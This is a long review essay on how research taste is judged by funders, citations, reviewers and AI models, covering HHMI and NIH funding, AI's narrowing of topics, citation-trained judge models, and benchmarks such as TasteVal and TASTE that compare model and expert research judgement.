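Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), who tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether more forgiving funding leads to bolder research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded people instead of projects. It appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and was lenient at the first review. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, and NIH was much less forgiving of failure. They compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists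 in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's work changed over time.

HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that ranked lower in citations than any they had written before their appointment, which Azoulay and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater risk-taking. But their total output rose by about as much, so the share of such papers hardly changed. The keywords of their papers, which became more novel and changed more after the appointment, are better evidence of risk-taking. However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its money and prestige may account for some of the difference.

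More recently, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015, using four measures of risk. NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by between 4 and 11 percentage points depending on the measure. It renewed novel research more often, so reviewers do not seem to dislike new ideas as such. The study judged risk by how each grant had turned out, so reviewers may have been reacting to failures they could see. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty may be sensible, but suspect it is too large in novel areas.

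NIH panels rely on expert judgement and not on a formula. Replacing metrics with taste would therefore not necessarily make science bolder.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with experts'. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total. The most common methods were mostly older kinds of machine learning, so the results may not apply to today's AI agents.

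Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Much of this gap probably reflects which scientists choose to use AI. In the supplement to the preprint of the same paper (2024), Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, some of whom began using AI in their third year. By the tenth year, those who used AI were publishing only 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. Even these smaller gains give an ambitious scientist a good reason to adopt AI.

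To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers that used AI at random from a field and measured the distance from the centre of the group to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and did the same for papers that did not use AI. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

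This comparison shows that AI papers cover less ground than the same number of other papers. But science as a whole may not have narrowed, because scientists may have written the AI papers on top of the work they would have done anyway. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could place them closer together. Hao and colleagues could check this by measuring the range of papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy.

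They suggest that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. In the supplement, they estimated how much data each topic had from how often its papers used words such as "dataset". This estimate's correlation with AI use was 0.24 before 2015 and 0.43 from 2023. A topic's earlier citations and how much funders prioritised it had almost no correlation with AI use. But a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics, and AI papers may use such words more often regardless of how much data a topic has.

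When Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten groups by the amount of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range within every group. The amount of data therefore helps explain which topics attract AI, but not why AI papers cluster among topics with similar amounts. They may cluster because researchers compete to improve results on well-known problems, where success is easy to demonstrate.

AI can also widen research by supplying data where there was little. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures, which scientists otherwise have to work out by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein have not yet seen a similar shift in early drug development.

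*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, although this depends on how scientists use AI. This is consistent with the narrowing of topics, since many papers can each contain something new and still be about much the same subject.

### What measures do well

According to Bocconi University, counting a scientist's citations was virtually impossible before the Science Citation Index appeared in the 1960s. Departments had to rely more on reputation and people they knew. *Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) tested what difference the index made. For technical reasons, the index covered only certain journals and years, so departments could see some of a scientist's citations but not others. If departments had recognised good work without the index, the visible and missing citations should have predicted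 equally well where scientists ended up.

The visible citations mattered more, and the index helped highly cited scientists move to stronger departments. In the published version, Hager and colleagues report that scientists from minorities and highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments benefited most. A crude measure can therefore correct some of the favouritism in human judgement. But visible citations also affected promotions and grants, which may have given scientists who were already ahead a further advantage.

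It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range of topics does. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the range of topics and either citations or how disruptive the research was. They take this as evidence that variety does not hold a field back, but it also gives little sign that variety helps by those two measures. Both measures are proxies and may miss the value of a neglected question.

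### What automation would add

Automation would make selection much faster. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a method spreads when one lab founds another, which in real life takes years. Anthropic's agents made about 150 attempts at each problem in two days. If a score rewards carelessness, a search like this could arrive at careless methods in days, while human institutions might take several generations of scientists.

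People also have motives that a search lacks unless someone builds them in. Smaldino and McElreath believe that most scientists want to discover the truth, and note that careers also depend on colleagues' respect. Capecchi ignored his reviewers because he believed in his idea. A program that used the reviewers' ratings as its score would have dropped his third project.

Choices would probably also become more uniform if most laboratories relied on the same few AI models and benchmarks. HHMI and NIH reward different things, so a scientist whose idea does not suit one may find support from the other. With shared models and benchmarks, an idea rejected in one laboratory's search would have less chance elsewhere. Anthropic's agents already tended to settle on similar methods.

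Faster production of papers could also make committees rely more on metrics, because they would have more papers to judge and no more time to read them. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows the analogy of adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

However, AI agents might improve rigour. Catching nearly all the careless labs would require replicating every published study several times, which Smaldino and McElreath thought implausible. Agents may soon make this practical for research done entirely on computers. Replication would do less to improve the choice of topics, because a sound result on an overcrowded topic would pass every time.

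## Can a model learn taste from citations and ratings?

Citations and reviewers' ratings are flawed measures, but they record millions of judgements by people who know their fields. A developer could train a model on those judgements and see whether it learns to recognise good research. If it does, it could score ideas that nobody has tested, which an automated search has no other way to do in most of science.

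### Learning to predict citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They started with 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts would favour old papers and busy fields, so the team compared only papers from the same narrow subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if the citation gap was at least eight and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. This gave them 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics.

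The judge model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, but it includes no explanation of why one paper was cited more.

Tong and colleagues then tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of papers that it had not seen in training. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The most accurate judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%. They also tried it on later papers and on other measures of approval:

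| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online and in the news | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The result for 2025 is the most useful because the training pairs ended in 2024. The judge did nearly as well (81.4%) on papers published after its base model was released, so it cannot have memorized them.

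These tests were easier than most choices between ideas. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The conference test used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores. A researcher with ten reasonable ideas for reducing arithmetic mistakes has to choose between options that are much closer in quality. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found a similar limit. The best model could tell with more than 80% accuracy whether experts had recommended an article, but was less than 50% accurate on finer distinctions such as how highly they had rated it.

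### Who judged the new ideas?

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. It does this eight times for each paper, and the judge compares every pair of proposals. The reward for each idea is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

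r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} s(o_i, o_j)

Here G is the number of ideas in the group, o_i is the idea being scored, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if the judge prefers o_i to o_j and 0 otherwise. An idea that the judge prefers to five of the other seven in its group scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

Every comparison has one winner, so the rewards in a group always average 0.5. Eight poor ideas receive the same total reward as eight excellent ones, so the reward alone cannot show whether the ideas are getting better.

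Tong and colleagues asked three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to compare ideas from before and after training, and took a majority vote. For the larger of the two idea generators, the ideas from after training won 81.5% of the comparisons. No scientist rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. The three models also received the same instructions as the judge in training, to say which of two papers had more citations, although neither paper existed.

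A control experiment suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with citations. When Tong and colleagues took rewards from a judge with no citation training, the idea generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons. Well over half of its gain therefore came from learning to produce ideas that an ordinary language model prefers. Training the judge on citations increased the gain, but only as measured by other language models.

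Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of their test pairs. But those pairs were made up of real papers written by people. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that language models are less reliable at comparing the novelty of two ideas when a machine wrote one of them, and that small changes to their instructions then affect their answers more. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that language models consistently rated machine-written research questions as highly novel when human experts did not.

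*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared such ratings with later publications. A language model proposed 200 ideas using only research from before June 2023, and Jiang checked whether they resembled papers from the next 30 months, giving more credit for matching highly cited ones. Among the 100 ideas from a system that had searched the literature, those that an AI judge rated more novel tended to score lower on this measure, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang warns that optimising for such a judge could produce impressive-sounding but empty ideas. This result is partly due to the measure, which gives no credit for ideas that nobody pursued, and truly original ideas are more likely to go unpursued.

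### Why TastyBench found so little

*TastyBench*, an early research update posted on the forum LessWrong, reported much less encouraging results on predicting citations. It took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which each gained citations over its first 15 months. A language model summarised each paper's core idea without its results, and other models chose between pairs of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even when told to consider only citations.

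The difference in results probably has more to do with the information the models received than with training. An abstract usually reports how well a method worked, which a researcher choosing an idea does not know yet. TastyBench is closer to her situation. Tong and colleagues also trained their judge, while TastyBench used models as they were, but this cannot be the main explanation, because GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on Tong and colleagues' test without special training.

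Part of the gap between the two studies may also come from testing different pairs. TastyBench's papers were all on much the same subject and all had at least 20 citations, so many of them had similar citation rates. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods of each paper, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking. If predictions and citation rates both followed a bell curve, a judge with that correlation would order about 68% of random pairs correctly, but about 81% of pairs whose citation rates were two standard deviations apart.

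Training seems to help more when the results are missing. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned papers from eight fields into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but no methods, results or authors. Models had to classify each paper by which of four journal tiers had published it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading general-purpose models averaged about 32%. The best models trained on a field's past publications scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

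Gong and colleagues used journals rather than citations because citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. An editor's decision comes closer to the time when someone must judge whether an idea deserves attention. But editors see the finished paper, and every pitch came from a completed, published project.

TastyBench raises the same concern about its own test. The test includes only papers whose experiments succeeded, so it gives little evidence of whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail. The paper also suggests that citation velocity may partly measure researchers' fame or access to computing power. Because it has no human scores for comparison, it concludes only that the models' taste was not superhuman and does not claim that it was worse than a person's.

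Adding more measures does not necessarily solve the problem. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, describe a "gold standard" for 300 papers in six fields. It combines seven scores, and more than half the weight goes to citations, the prestige of the journal, and how large and international the team is. Adding an author from another country can therefore raise a paper's "taste" score. The researchers set the weights by how well each score predicted citations and journal prestige in quantum physics.

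The benchmark tested ten leading models. Most did better when they could look up a paper's citations, journal and authors, as expected given how the standard works. The models' scores on three components meant to capture novelty and disruption had almost no correlation with the standard. The models may have judged badly, but those components also come from formulas, which may be wrong. The benchmark has no expert ratings to help determine which is the case, though Gao and colleagues suggest adding some.

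### What scientists thought of machine-written ideas

The largest set of expert ratings comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study that James Evans and Honglin Bao led at the University of Chicago. The researchers took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave the puzzles and some background to 26 language models, which proposed hypotheses without seeing those in the preprints. They then asked the preprint authors to rate five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

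Automated judges did not agree well with these scientists. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the same hypotheses, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. The models gave nearly everything a fairly good score, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use the extremes of the scale made little difference. The models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the machine's ideas an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36.

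All three judges were fairly old models by the end of 2026. *InsightPro* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and three experts on 72 research ideas, slightly higher than the experts' correlation with one another. The sample is much smaller than Bao and colleagues', but it suggests that their result may already be out of date for the best models.

Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability, while the best ready-made judges were close to chance. Bao and colleagues note that these rates are higher than the 61% rate at which human reviewers agree on which of two conference papers is better, but those reviewers were judging whole papers in other fields, so the comparison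 does not show that the model would beat a reviewer at the same task.

A version trained only on novelty was right about feasibility between 41% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. A search that used novelty ratings as its score would therefore probably drift towards ideas that scientists consider impractical.

A model trained on these ratings could learn the raters' biases. The raters were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated these as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. How likely they thought a hypothesis was to be true influenced their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the machine's ideas, though they did not rate them lower. All the raters knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of this reluctance may reflect their opinion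 of AI.

The models were biased against proposing null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect does not exist. People proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those cases no model did.

Bao and colleagues looked for similar changes in 39 million medicine and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts reporting a null result had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine. The typical subject matter of both fields also began to shift faster, and the range of topics in medicine narrowed after a brief expansion. These changes fit the idea that scientists pick the safest of a machine's suggestions, but the researchers could not identify which papers AI had influenced. They ruled out AI polishing as the explanation for the drop in null results by having a language model polish 100,000 older abstracts,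 which did not change how often null statements appeared.

### One researcher's taste

A model trained on thousands of people's ratings learns something like an average, but researchers want different things. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to learn the preferences of seven researchers in quantum algorithms from 15 comparisons each. The system scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth. It starts with a general model of how these criteria affect preferences, then adjusts the weights and adds rules to fit each researcher.

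Some researchers made opposite choices between the same two proposals, so no single ranking could have suited them all. Yet the personal adjustments barely improved the predictions, raising the score from 0.680 for the general model to 0.693 for the personalised one, where 1 is perfect. With ten test comparisons for each of seven people, this is equivalent to about one more correct comparison out of 70. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn much about a person.

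A live trial gave more promising results. Twenty researchers in several fields explored proposals using both the personalised system and a language model that had the same record of their earlier choices. When the two ranked proposals differently and the researcher showed more interest in one proposal, the personalised system had ranked that proposal higher 68% of the time.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data on fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate model on each set of ratings. The model trained on the second researcher's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas that researcher preferred 80% of the time. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted the second researcher's preferences correctly 75% of the time, but a model trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model,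 did so only 46% of the time. The two researchers' tastes were evidently much closer to each other than to Haiku's.

Gu and colleagues then used the predictions of each researcher's model to train an idea generator for that researcher. The researchers preferred these generators' ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 60 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because choosing at random would produce a result at least as good about 8% of the time.

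These studies measure whether a person likes the suggestions, not what happens to the research. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, stored one researcher's values and habits of reasoning in a database that AI agents could consult. The agents looked for better ways to steer a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. Zhang and colleagues ran the project twice, once with the database and once without.

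The run without the researcher's taste produced the best trained controller. But only the run with that taste explored ways for the robot to adapt after training. It also applied lessons from one line of research to others, while the run without taste kept rediscovering them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste changed the direction of the work but not the score. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Even with many runs, the score could not have shown whether the new direction was worth more, because it measured only how often the robot reached its goal.

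### Is predicting approval the same as having taste?

A model can predict citations without being able to identify good papers. Suppose that citations depend equally on a paper's quality and how fashionable it is, and that these two traits are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. A model that detected fashion perfectly but couldn't detect quality would pick the more-cited of two papers 75% of the time, but the better one only half the time. It would pick the more-cited paper more often when the two papers' citation counts were far apart.

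Tong and colleagues checked some explanations of this kind by testing the judge on pairs linked to the same computer scientist, from the same subfield and the same three months, and on other pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than which authors and broad topics were popular. However, papers on the same topic can still differ in how fashionable their methods are. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which also trains a model to predict citations, acknowledges that judging the model by citations is then circular. A model that scores well on such a test may have learned the measure's flaws along with its merits.

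Using the model's predictions as a reward also steers the search toward ideas that the model overrates. The model learned from abstracts of completed work, whereas the idea generator writes abstracts for work that nobody has done, and can easily claim a large improvement from an experiment that was never run. Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and by deducting points for unsupported claims and for repackaging old work. Tong and colleagues' win rate has no such deductions. They acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest carrying some of them out.

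If many people followed a judge's recommendations, they could also make its predictions come true. Suppose that 100 laboratories work on arithmetic mistakes and a popular judge recommends calculators over retraining. If 50 of them switch, they will write more papers on calculators and cite one another. The next version of the judge will learn from those citations that calculators were the better choice. Testing it on later papers is normally a good safeguard, but here it would make the judge look more accurate than before.

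This effect is a risk but has not yet been observed in such judges. Bao and colleagues note, however, that AI literature search tools tend to bring up highly cited work, which could have a similar effect. A funder could measure the judge's effect by randomly withholding its recommendations from some laboratories and checking whether it predicted their citations as well as those of the other laboratories.

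### Do people learn taste any differently?

Defenders of these models can reply that people also learn taste from a community. Students learn what counts as a good question from supervisors, reviewers and the papers that everyone around them admires, and few scientists would have taste if learning from approval ruled it out.

Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought that good critics could set a standard of taste by agreeing. Gong and colleagues make a related argument about journals. Individual reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance, yet thousands of their decisions sort papers into fairly consistent tiers. On this view, much of a field's taste exists only in its collective decisions, and a model trained on all of them might learn more of it than any one person could.

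This is a good answer to the claim that a model cannot have taste because it learned from other people's opinions. But a student also runs experiments, and sometimes finds that a widely admired idea fails or that a dismissed one works. Tong and colleagues' judge never gets such correction. If a whole field underrates a question, papers on it will get too few citations, and training on more citations will only make the judge more confident in the field's mistake.

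Communities also change their minds about what makes research good. Bao and colleagues think that a model can learn a field's current taste, but that learning how scientists criticise and revise their standards is harder. A judge trained on old citations could be retrained as those standards changed, but it would be following changes scientists had made. To help change the standards, a model would need grounds for departing from its training data. AI agents that run their own experiments could acquire such grounds, at least on questions that an experiment can settle.

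## How does machine research judgement compare with experts'?

The models in the previous section learned to predict what researchers approve of. In 2026, several groups tested machine judgement more directly by giving models and experts the same decisions to make and comparing the results. The best models beat experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem. They did much less well at judging proposals and choosing questions, although experts also agreed less with one another about those.

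### Experiments on a fixed problem

In TasteVal, a person or a model designs the experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn used the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, for everyone and did not tell it whether its instructions came from a human, so differences in programming skill had little effect on the results.

The eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models cannot learn the answers, but they published one task that they did not use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The score gives every language equal weight. An equal split would give each language about 56 million tokens, but there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu. The researcher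 has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the rest and in what order the model should read it all.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

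The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach the score / model's hours to reach the score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert takes the full 40 hours to reach her final score and the model reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. This comparison provides little information about models far above or below the experts, so they compare each model with a reference closer to its own level and convert the result.

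Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because the multipliers varied greatly between tasks. The interval was calculated with the experts' best attempts held fixed, so it does not account for the chance that other experts would have done better or worse.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost only $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay. A laboratory could run the model about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt.

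### The same result sooner, or a better one?

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much computing time each participant used. They set a deliberately naive solution at 0 and the best expert's result at 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
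| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to match their results, but its final results were only 14% better. The leading models' compute multiplier, which measures this saving in computing time, doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Their final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change of pace.

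These findings are compatible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier about fourfold. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the score rose only 13%, but the multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Progress on a task usually slows as the score improves, so near the experts' level a small lead in score can represent many hours of computing. Some of the acceleration in the multiplier may therefore come from this slowdown rather than from models improving faster at research.

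Which measure matters more depends on what a laboratory needs. Halving the time to a known standard is valuable if processors are scarce. But the final score, which has improved much more slowly, is the better guide if the laboratory hopes for results that experts would not have reached at all.

### Is this taste, or skill at raising a score?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model optimises a number, which is a small part of research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) wanted to know whether TasteVal's results would carry over from the "much cleaner field of AI R&D" to a messier one. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of the objection, writing that the strongest solutions contained no novel ideas and that models have mainly got better at adjusting settings and adapting known methods.

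To check for originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published components, and "Modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component. An "Invented" submission had to include a component that did not exist in the literature, and none did. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked through about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts and found no inventions.

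The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the lack of invention does not distinguish the models from people. It may mean that these tasks do not need new ideas, or that 40 hours of computing is too little to develop one. Epoch AI's test, in which agents failed to match a recent human invention, is better evidence about originality.

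The models were worse than the best experts at handling random variation. In particular, they failed to repeat experiments with new seeds. Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and rarely stopped one early unless the code had a bug. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. TasteVal probably understates the harm these habits do, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed its scoring to be quick and low in noise. In a noisier field, a researcher who does not measure the noise will often build on a lucky result.

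Having a clean score may also have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the models' multipliers roughly halved, though with so few tasks the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of four fifths. The experts had worked with the score visible, so nobody knows whether hiding it would have slowed them just as much.

Two further experiments give some idea of where the models' skill comes from. In the first, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest thinking setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could idle while waiting for an experiment. It began to predict results and to list conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by about 38% and its cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance. These results suggest that thinking harder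 about which experiment to run still brings worthwhile returns, though Sourbut had suspected that they would diminish sharply.

The other experiment tested whether models could predict results. Several models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four tasks, along with the earlier experiments in each attempt, and estimated each experiment's score. The baseline was to guess that each score would equal the previous one. The best models closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This progress is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, so much of the recent gain in efficiency probably comes from something other than predicting what will work, such as responding better to results.

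### Where should a project go next?

In TasteVal, a model can correct a poor choice after seeing the result. Anthropic instead tested single decisions from real research sessions, which took place between January and March 2026 and involved open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's in 64% of the 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn.

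Comparing a model with a researcher at moments when the researcher had gone wrong favours the model. Suppose the two are equally skilled, but have their good and bad moments independently. The model would win 75% of the time on the worse half of the researcher's decisions and 25% of the time on the better half.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in about 20% of them. Both figures are slightly below what equal skill would produce, which suggests that Anthropic's researchers were still somewhat better than the models. The comparison is rough because the 20% covers several models and the chosen moments were not exact halves of anyone's decisions. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion and found its problems.

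Anthropic wrote that people still had an advantage in picking important problems, deciding which results to believe and recognising when to give up on an approach. The first is problem choice, but the other two are part of experimental taste, where TasteVal's later results look more favourable to machines.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested a larger decision. They showed eight models from 2025 the goal and results of a machine learning project and two directions for further work. The project's researchers had recommended one direction, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. The models chose the recommended direction both times in 45 to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random choice.

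Ten people judged 23 of these pairs, seeing each in only one order, and chose the recommended direction 61% of the time. If we count a model's inconsistent answers as half right to make the scores comparable, the weakest model scores between 54 and 59% and the strongest about 75%. Even these older models were therefore in roughly the same range as people, though the human sample is too small for a closer comparison.

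Trehan and Chopra do not treat the recommended direction as the correct one. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative. The models often favoured testing a method at larger scale or in more settings. This could be a bias or a sensible preference, and nobody can tell which without pursuing both directions.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tried to find proposals that experts do agree on. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has thought to test a monitoring system against.

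Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so no one could directly raise it by persuading someone else.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. But among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by making confidence a better sign that others would agree.

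In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, a difference that more careful reading would not resolve.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. To estimate how well people would do, they randomly chose a score for each proposal from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal that the first researcher preferred got the higher score 77% of the time. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and they report 83% agreement on these.

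The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily change a score by ten percentage points, so 60% is barely better than chance. No other model clearly beat chance, not even Claude Opus 5, which had outperformed the experts on TasteVal.

The labels themselves contain errors, which makes the gap between 60% and 77% look smaller than it is. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher identifies it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

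q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time identifies the better proposal about 64% of the time. If researchers agree only 53% of the time, as they did at first, q is 0.62, and even a perfect judge would match the labels only 62% of the time. Without the filtering, the benchmark could hardly have distinguished excellent judgement from poor.

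Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. This explains some of Fable 5's errors. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

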